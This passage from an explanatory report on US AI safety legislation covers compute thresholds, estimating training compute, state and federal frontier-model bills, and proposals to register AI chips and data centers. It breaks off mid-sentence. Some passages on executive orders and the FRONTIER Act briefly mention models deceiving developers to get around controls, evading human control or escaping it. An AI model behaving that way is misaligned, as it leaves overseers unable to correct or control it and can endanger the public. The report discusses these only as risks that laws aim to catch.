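# Compute thresholds and hardware monitoring in US AI safety bills

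## Training compute, AI chips and how a bill decides what it covers

Several bills before the US Congress would put legal duties on the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Legislators have mostly separated these systems from the far larger number of others by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes this as the most common way for laws to define "frontier models", the most advanced models of their time. The figure above which duties apply is called a compute threshold, and in US bills it is usually 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Other proposals target hardware instead, and would require owners to register, report or locate the specialized chips on which AI runs and the data centers that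 house them.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. During training, a computer passes text through the model in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), compares the model's prediction with the text that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Computers usually do it in floating-point format, a way of storing approximate decimal numbers. Training compute is therefore measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

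FLOP measure the total number of operations, which is easy to confuse with the operations per second that chip makers quote as a chip's speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken compute to the distance a car has traveled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, which can do 312 trillion operations per second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^26 operations in that week would take more than 500,000 A100s.

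For most language models a short formula gives the total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, according to the appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. Researchers still count this way. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses a more detailed expression for the size of the network, with a term for the length of the text, but keeps the factor of six.

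Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold. A model with twice the parameters and half the text would take the same amount of compute, so a compute threshold doesn't fix a model's size or the amount of its training data.

The formula should count only the parameters used to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some parts of the network. If a tenth of the trillion parameters were active at a time, training on the same 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the passage. Attention takes more computation as passages get longer, but in practice the omission matters little unless they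 are very long. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% apart.

### From operations to chips and dollars

Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and utilization, which is the share of peak speed the chips actually achieve. The same formula shows how many chips would have to run, and for how long, to reach 10^26 operations.

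Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at close to 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. No chip sustains its peak, because it has to wait for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues put utilization, the share of peak speed a chip achieves, at 20% to 60% in language model training. At 40%, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips running continuously.

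At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. That estimate doubles to about $280 million at 20% utilization and drops to about $93 million at 60%. It covers only chip time for the one run, not salaries, data or earlier experiments. Newer chips also do more work per dollar, so the price of 10^26 operations falls over the years while a threshold written into a statute stays fixed. Still, a developer would know it was spending this much on a training run, and no ordinary university laboratory or small start-up could afford it.

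Training runs of 10^26 operations were already feasible in 2024. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, and by July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a cluster of 100,000 in Memphis. At 40% utilization, a cluster that size passes 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware calculation. A developer can supply chip counts and running times without disclosing the model's design or the size of its training set, and whoever rents out the chips can roughly confirm those figures. The parameter formula is easier to apply before training starts because it requires only the developer's training plan. The two methods agree well when all the inputs are known, and their results have differed by at most a factor of two when outsiders have had to guess some inputs. The European Commission (2025), which applies a lower threshold of 10^25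 under the European Union's AI Act, accepts either method in its guidelines for model providers if the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

There is more room for dispute about which operations to count. The European Commission wants developers to include fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) and generating artificial training data that they keep private, even data they discard. It lets them leave out safety evaluations, exploratory research, and the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs help to train a smaller one. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest run, partly for the practical reason that developers fine-tune the same model many times, and partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, with 14% the largest ordinary case they knew of. Those figures date from 2024. Companies have since released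 models with extensive training in step-by-step reasoning after pre-training, so counting only pre-training could now leave out much more compute. Erben and colleagues found that, apart from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the developers of these models had not disclosed how they divided their compute among the stages.

### Executive Order 14110

The figure of 10^26 entered US policy on October 30, 2023, when President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Pistillo and colleagues count it as the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security.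 Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Such a definition is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order also set numerical thresholds that would apply until the department set its own technical conditions. The right-hand column converts these thresholds using the H100 figures and $2 price above.

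| What the order covered | Line | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations | 69 million chip-hours, $140 million |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | 69,000 chip-hours, $140,000 |
| A computing cluster in one data center, with links of over 100 gigabits per second | 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 chips |

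The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, within reach of a university department. The cluster threshold is a computing speed, and Heim and Koessler point out that it applies to the mere possession of machines, which can run finished models for customers as well as train new ones. Section 4.2 of the order sets all three thresholds but does not explain how they were chosen.

Companies whose models exceeded the compute thresholds had to report their training plans, their protection against theft and sabotage, who held the model's parameters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. Cluster owners had to report where their machines were and how much computing power they had. The order also told the department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. None of these provisions required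 developers to ask permission.

The stated purpose was to make sure, and to check, that the country would always have "safe, reliable, and effective AI", not least for national defense and critical infrastructure. That purpose follows from the order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about the industries that defense depends on. When the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in the Federal Register (2024) that September, it argued that the government had to know whether US companies were building models that military suppliers could use, whether those models were reliable and secure, and what an adversary might do with them.

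The proposal asked for quarterly reports. It counted as training any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, which is broader than Heim and Koessler advised. Chips often carry out a multiplication and an addition as one combined step, and the department said to count that step as two operations. A developer who counted it as one would have reported half the compute. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds at the time, and that 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". The next generation of models would reach that threshold.

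President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, along with dozens of others. The reasons given in the revocation, printed in the Federal Register (2025), are objections to diversity programs, border policy, climate policy and overregulation of business, and none is specific to AI. California and New York have since written the order's 10^26 threshold into their own laws.

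### What a bill can target, and what it can require

A training compute threshold determines which models a bill covers, and the duties fall on whoever made them. Some duties, such as protecting employees who report dangers, make sense only for a company as a whole, so a bill has to define a class of developers for them. The usual term is "frontier developer", meaning a company or other body that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Regulating the developer also lets the law cover what the company does between releases.

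A duty attached to a chip can begin at its sale, before anyone uses it to train a model, and can follow the chip from owner to owner. A duty attached to a data center, like the 2023 executive order's threshold for computing clusters, covers many chips at once in a building that is hard to hide. Neither duty gives the government much information about what the chips are doing unless the law also requires it.

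A law can also forbid a use, whatever the technology. Sexton gives the example of the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, regardless of how much compute went into the tool.

The duties a bill imposes matter as much as whom it covers. Reporting is the lightest duty and made up most of what the 2023 order imposed. Testing takes more work, and lawmakers must decide whether the developer, an outside auditor or the government does it. Under a permit system, a developer must wait for approval before training or releasing a model. A ban can apply to a single model that an official judges too dangerous or to a whole category of activity. A badly placed threshold does more harm when the duty is heavier, because an unnecessary permit may delay a company by months, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time.

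Federal policy has moved quickly along this range. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to work with companies on AI security (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The order encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release and explicitly prohibits any licensing requirement (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). By December, stricter federal proposals had emerged. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release, which in their view would formalize what the administration was already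 doing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

### From draft to law

These proposals are at different stages, though news reports often call all of them "bills". A model bill is written by an outside group in the hope that a legislator will take it up; it has no official standing. A discussion draft comes from members of Congress who want comments before they commit themselves, and the SAFE AI Act was at this stage in early December 2026. An introduced bill has a number and a sponsor, and goes to a committee. The FRONTIER Act got this far in July 2026 as a stand-alone measure taken from a larger package, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Committee approval makes a vote of the full chamber possible but does not guarantee one. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this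 Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Sponsors can instead attach a measure to the defense bill that Congress passes every year, though negotiators may remove it when they reconcile the House and Senate versions. A bill becomes law when both chambers have passed the same text and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. Governors can veto state bills too, as California's did with SB 1047, a bill with a 10^26 threshold that the legislature passed in 2024. Bills in Congress lapse when a two-year Congress ends. The present one ends on January 3, 2027, after which sponsors will have to reintroduce anything not yet enacted.

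## The case for covering only the largest training runs

Supporters of compute thresholds favor them in large part because few developers can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The sponsors' announcement of the FRONTIER Act, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, praising it for focusing on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

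Heim and Koessler make the argument at greater length. They compare training compute with other things a regulator could measure, such as a model's capabilities or number of users, and judge compute the most suitable for now. Much of their reasoning concerns what a regulator can find out and how early.

### What compute reveals, and when

A developer can calculate a run's compute from its training plans and notify the government months before there is a model to examine. Capability tests can't be run until at least part of the training is done, and users can't be counted until the model is released. That is too late for some precautions. A duty to guard a model's parameters, for example, has to start before training ends, because a thief who copies them that day can run the model.

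Other people can also check how much compute a developer used, at least roughly. The two methods of estimating it have differed by at most a factor of two, so the runs open to serious dispute should mostly lie between about 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations. A developer could avoid the law by training with less compute than the threshold, but other things being equal it would then get a weaker model.

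That last step assumes that more compute produces more capable models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* measured the relationship using loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When developers divide compute sensibly between model size and data, loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. A thousand times the compute reduces it by about 29%. Modest reductions in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* compared eight versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, all trained on the same amount of text. The version with 13 billion parameters added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while the version with 175 billion, trained with about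 14 times as much compute, got essentially all of them right.

This is good evidence for models that one laboratory built in the same way at the same time, but weaker evidence for comparing models from different companies or years. Training methods improve, so a newer model may need much less compute to reach the same ability. Supporters of a threshold can accept this limitation because they need compute only to identify the models worth examining, which takes less precision than ranking them correctly.

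The cost of compute also matters for fairness to small developers. Suppose staff, testing and an outside audit cost a company $3 million. For a developer spending $140 million on a run of 10^26 operations, that adds about 2%. A run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million at the same prices, so the same $3 million would more than double the developer's bill. A university group would probably abandon the project. With a threshold at 10^26, the group would not have to consider whether its model might count as dangerous. A vaguer definition could leave that question open until a court answered it.

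### A filter for closer scrutiny

Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as an "initial filter". Similarly, US law requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury so that investigators know where to look, although most of these transactions are innocent and the amount alone doesn't prove a crime.

For AI, a developer whose training run crossed the threshold would have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. Any further restrictions would depend on the results. Two models trained with the same compute could therefore face quite different safeguards if only one of them gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. Heim and Koessler advise against basing such restrictions on compute alone. Their argument supports requiring reporting or testing at 10^26 operations much better than it supports banning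 larger training runs or making every developer above that line wait for a permit.

If a compute threshold misses a dangerous model, the harm can be much larger than the time a developer loses reporting on a harmless one. Later tests won't catch the missed model because they apply only to models above the threshold. Heim and Koessler respond that regulators should update the threshold and bring in other measures as the technology changes. The case for using the threshold as a filter therefore depends on someone having the authority and information to make those changes, which is not guaranteed once a legislature has fixed the threshold in a statute.

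### How the states drew the line

California's SB 1047, from 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" at a cost of more than $100 million, calculated from average market prices for cloud computing when training began. Because the bill counted integer (whole-number) operations as well as floating-point ones, a developer could not avoid it by switching number formats. The bill also covered fine-tuned versions of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

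Because a model had to meet both conditions, the cost test would have become the stricter one as chips got cheaper. On H100s, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million when a chip-hour costs about $1.45. If the price fell to $1, a developer could perform about 1.44 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million, and the bill would not have applied to smaller runs. Falling prices would in effect have raised the compute threshold, which fits the aim of sparing cheap projects, although cheaper chips don't make a model less dangerous.

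SB 1047 imposed heavy duties on the developers it covered, including maintaining the ability to shut a model down completely and undergoing yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he considered the size and cost of models a poor guide to their risks.

A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold for a "frontier model" but drops the cost test. The total includes compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modifications by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information when releasing it and report serious safety incidents to the state. A "large frontier developer", whose revenue combined with that of its affiliates exceeded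 $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

So California came to use compute to identify the models it regulates and revenue to decide how much their developers must do. This burdens a young company less than SB 1047 would have, but two companies with equally dangerous models can have different duties because one has more revenue.

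New York's RAISE Act was at first closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if that cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments replaced these tests with definitions modeled on California's, including the $500 million revenue threshold. As of early December 2026, the act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

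The Illinois legislature followed in spring 2026 with SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a closely related state law on frontier safety. By then, federal legislators who wanted a single national standard had a fairly settled model to copy or displace.

### The Great American AI Act and its revenue floor

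Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in early June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the release came within a few weeks of the Illinois vote and the president's executive order on AI security. The draft is nearly 300 pages long and covers many other subjects, including worker retraining and research on liquid cooling.

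The draft defines a frontier model much as California does, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Unlike California, it counts a company that trained such a model as a frontier developer only if the company and its affiliates also had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. If that revenue was above $500 million, the company is a large frontier developer.

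SB 53 uses revenue only to determine how many duties a frontier developer has, but the June draft also used it to determine whether a company was a frontier developer at all. Under that draft, a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing for sale could have trained the most powerful model in the world without meeting the definition. If it released its first product in January 2027 and earned billions that year, it would have qualified only in January 2028, because the test used revenue from the previous calendar year.

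A revenue floor adds little protection for small companies, its usual justification, because none of them could afford a training run large enough to be covered. It mostly exempts companies funded by investors or a wealthy owner, some of which might spend years on research before selling anything.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

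### What counts under the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the sponsors, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving on the first draft.

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (A font error makes the copy on Trahan's website display this number as "10✖26", but the file's underlying text and the sponsors' summary both have 10^26.) A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on DNA sequences would probably not qualify, and the bill, unlike the 2023 executive order, has no lower threshold for biological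 models.

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the model is a frontier model. The definition doesn't mention compute used to generate artificial training data, which the European Commission counts.

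It is unclear whether a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model would be covered. If the original run took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the finished model exceeds the threshold even if the start-up added almost no compute. The definition of a frontier developer suggests that the start-up would not be covered, because it refers to an entity that has trained a frontier model using the required amount of compute. California's wording is clearer, since it refers to the compute the developer itself used or intends to use.

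### Three sizes of developer

The FRONTIER Act has no revenue requirement at its lowest tier. Any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model is a frontier developer. The two higher tiers depend on money, which the Commerce Department would count together with that of affiliates over the preceding 36 months:

- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
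- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

A company enters a tier only if it meets both of the tier's conditions. The spending total includes training, modification, security and evaluation, however the company records them. The definition does not list the cost of running finished models for customers, so a company with many users could spend far more on AI overall than the total that determines its tier. The test applies on the first day of each month, so it would cover a fast-growing company sooner than the yearly test in the June draft.

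A few hypothetical developers illustrate how much the choice of test matters. Each has trained one model using more than 10^26 operations. Revenue is annual, and AI spending is a three-year total.

| Developer | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory: no revenue, $3 billion in AI spending | Frontier developer | Outside the definition | Frontier developer |
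| AI start-up: $200 million in revenue, $1.5 billion in AI spending | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large |
| Retail chain: $40 billion in revenue, $400 million in AI spending | Large | Large | Frontier developer |
| Leading AI company: $20 billion in revenue, $40 billion in AI spending | Large | Large | Very large |

The retail chain drops to the lowest tier because its billions come from selling groceries, which seems a better result than California's. The start-up moves up, which is reasonable enough given how much it spends on AI. The July bill also covers the research laboratory, but without revenue the laboratory cannot rise above the lowest tier, however much it spends. Removing the minimum for the lowest tier solved only part of the problem that the June draft had created.

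In the sponsors' announcement, Franklin said the bill tied coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments". That describes the upper tiers, but coverage in the lowest tier depends only on compute, so a small company that managed to train a model using more than 10^26 operations would have duties from the start.

### Duties at each tier

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Under the bill, the report must include the release date, languages, intended use and restrictions, along with any assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its safety framework. Only large developers have to write such a framework, so a developer in the lowest tier that has none could apparently comply by publishing the equivalent of a product data sheet. The public would then learn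 little about a model from the research laboratory in the table, even though that model might be as capable as any on the market.

The duty to report incidents is stronger. A developer must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a "critical safety incident" has occurred. The term covers stolen or altered parameters, loss of control, and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform a law enforcement agency. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million a day.

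The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

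A large frontier developer takes on these additional duties:

- It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it protects its models from theft and how it decides whether to release them or use them internally, and must comply with it. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements.
- Each year it must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has followed the framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.
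- It must send the department a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.
- It must register with the department, disclose its main owners and pay a fee.

Registration is less restrictive than a license because, although the developer must have a current statement on file to build or operate a frontier model, the bill gives officials no general power to refuse a statement on the grounds that they consider the model unsafe. The public report is due only on release, so without the reports on internal use, a company could use a powerful model in its own laboratories for months without telling anyone outside about its risks.

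At the top tier, a company must also retain an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the department. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that auditors of large developers, one tier down, check whether a company has kept to its framework, while verifiers of very large developers must also judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough.

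The verifier gets access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and reports at least every six months. The bill gives the company 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier another seven days to say whether that response is adequate. The verifier's benchmark is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot of discretion to a private organization. It would have to compare, say, faster drug research with a small chance of a deadly epidemic, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

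An unfavorable report does not automatically stop a release. The company must respond to the recommendations, and the text leaves the "circumstances mandating corrective action" to later rules. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

### Emergency orders

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This power applies to frontier developers of every size, including the research laboratory with no revenue, and does not require a referral. It is the bill's clearest example of Heim and Koessler's approach, because compute makes a model eligible for an order but only a finding about the particular danger justifies one.

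A provisional order can be based on a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary decides there is no time. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the secretary renews it based on a new finding. Violations carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

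Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order against a model also applies to modified versions of it and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The bill sets no separate compute threshold for these models, so an order could cover a small distilled model that would not qualify as a frontier model by itself. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them. The power to issue orders would still not cover an unrelated company that built a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations.

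### Which state laws it would displace

In return for these duties, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or verification of how developers handle it, and incident reporting. In the sponsors' announcement, Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard", and Peters contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork". The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws this clause targets. The word "new" leaves some room for argument over laws already in force, but the summary shows that the sponsors intend the clause to block laws like these three.

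States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children, set rules for their own agencies and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers. The preemption is narrower than the June draft's, which covered state regulation of model development in general. It has no expiry date, whereas the draft's would have ended after three years.

The preemption clause may reach further than the federal duties do. It defines an AI developer as an entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no compute threshold. This probably makes little difference for disclosure and auditing, because those parts of the clause refer to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models. The part on incident reporting refers more broadly to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Read literally, it could prevent a state from requiring a developer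 below 10^26 to report such incidents, even though no federal duty would replace the state requirement.

### Where the bill stands

The House referred the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that the new version still relies on independent verification organizations and contains no binding federal safety standards, but would no longer override stronger state laws. They also reported that Obernolte is still in talks with her and has not formally joined the revised bill. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the revision to both of them, but the later report is more specific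 about his position. If that report is right, the change that made the bill more acceptable to the states has left it, at least for now, without its leading Republican sponsor.

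## The case for registering chips and data centers

Under the FRONTIER Act and the state laws it resembles, a developer's duties depend on whether its training run reaches 10^26 operations, and at first only the developer knows whether it has. A company that undercounts, or that tells nobody it is training a large model, gives officials little reason to look. The outside auditors in the FRONTIER Act don't solve this problem, because a company hires them only once it accepts that the law applies to it.

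Hardware monitoring, meaning any legal duty that tells the government where AI chips are, who holds them or what they are doing, would give officials a second source of information. It is attractive because the equipment is hard to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is more than 50,000 average American homes use. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would cost $2.5 billion. The power company, the chip seller and the local planning office would all know about a data center that size. Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones, so a record of sales could begin with very few firms. There also seem to be few owners, as the Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register that at most 15 companies exceed its thresholds.

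With a registry, officials could use the hardware calculation to work out the most computing a developer could have done. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s reports a 60-day training run of 5 × 10^25 operations. At 40% utilization, those chips could have performed about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, four times as many. The difference wouldn't prove that the company lied, because it may also have used the chips to run experiments and answer customers' questions. But officials would have a specific question to ask the company and an address where they could send it.

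The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked the Commerce Department for such a registry. Chaudhry (2024), in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, recommended one that would track large concentrations of computing hardware. He also proposed a confidential channel through which employees of AI companies could report things that management had not.

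### The Center for AI Policy's two model bills

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, included hardware monitoring in a much broader regulatory scheme. It posted the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* in March 2024 and formally announced it in April. The bill was meant to correspond to one part of an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI. A rewritten version followed a year later. Both are model bills, and no member of Congress introduced either.

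The 2024 version would have created a new federal agency and sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, a long commentary on the bill, quotes the definitions:

- Low concern: less than 10^24 operations in the final training run. The developer has no duties.
- Medium concern: 10^24 operations or more. The developer registers its training plan in advance, including the maximum compute and the place of training, and tests the system every month.
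- High concern: the system has at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or is at or very near the frontier. The developer needs permits.
- Extremely high concern: the agency would write the definition within a year.

The compute figure was a starting point for the two lowest levels, and the agency would rely on capabilities for the rest. If a medium-concern system scored 80% on any of a set of benchmarks, it counted as high concern, and its developer had to stop training and report. The bill therefore used compute as a filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, but attached much heavier duties to the systems that the filter caught.

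A developer of a high-concern system would have needed separate permits for its hardware, its training run, possession of the model's parameters, and deployment. The hardware permit would have covered only one collection of chips, so a company that substantially expanded its cluster would have had to apply again. Officials would have judged the application by the owner's plans for checking customers, keeping out hackers and preventing physical theft. Panels of three would have decided applications, normally within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators.

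Another section dealt with tracking high-performance AI hardware, and the center's announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists reporting among the hardware provisions. Mowshowitz supported the idea but asked what hardware would count. A duty to report only chips found in data centers would fall on cloud companies and AI developers, but a slightly lower threshold could include gaming graphics cards.

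The center wanted to regulate only the most advanced general-purpose systems because it was concerned with catastrophic risks. In *Model Legislation*, it says it specializes in risks that could kill millions of people or cause civilization to collapse, rather than in job loss, bias or invasion of privacy. Programs that forecast the weather or detect credit card fraud pose no such risk, so the 2024 bill offered developers of specialized systems a fast-track form of less than two pages.

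Even so, the first version was not very narrow. A run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million, which many start-ups could pay. Mowshowitz, who agreed with most of the bill's aims, thought the threshold should have been higher.

The Center for AI Policy changed its approach in the Responsible AI Act of 2025. According to its announcement (2025), the bill exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow AI with limited applications.

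| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Where duties begin | 10^24 operations in the final training run | $1 billion in training spending, general-purpose systems only |
| Who examines the system | Three-member panels at the new agency | Independent auditors, whose findings a new federal office reviews |
| Hardware | Permits for each collection of chips, and tracking of high-performance chips | Minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks at AI data centers |

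At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion pays for about 7 × 10^26 operations. A developer that spent $700 million on a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the usual compute threshold, could have had no duties if it trained nothing else. That is a large gap to leave in order to spare small companies, since a $100 million floor would have spared nearly all of them too. The center described the 2025 text as more ambitious than anything Congress was then discussing, and said legislators could use parts of it without giving the center credit.

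### S. 5616: data centers and their customers

On December 19, 2024, five senators introduced a bill with hardware provisions, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, sponsored it with Republican Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later, and AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct. The bill would have applied separate rules to models, buildings and sales.

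The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber operations. The model must also be "accessible to users in the United States". That condition is awkward because a developer takes on duties when it starts a training run, before any user can have access to the model. A company that kept a finished model for its own research could also argue that it had no users. The Commerce Department would recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, but only Congress could make them.

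S. 5616 defines a "covered data center" as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. The owner would have to report their name and the facility's location to a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, but not how many chips are inside, who rents them or what they are doing. Executive Order 14110 also required reports to include each cluster's total computing power, which an official needs for the calculation that makes a registry useful.

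The rules on sales go further. Within a year the office would issue know-your-customer rules for companies that sell AI chips or rent out computing over the internet, to follow whenever they deal with foreign persons. A seller would have to collect:

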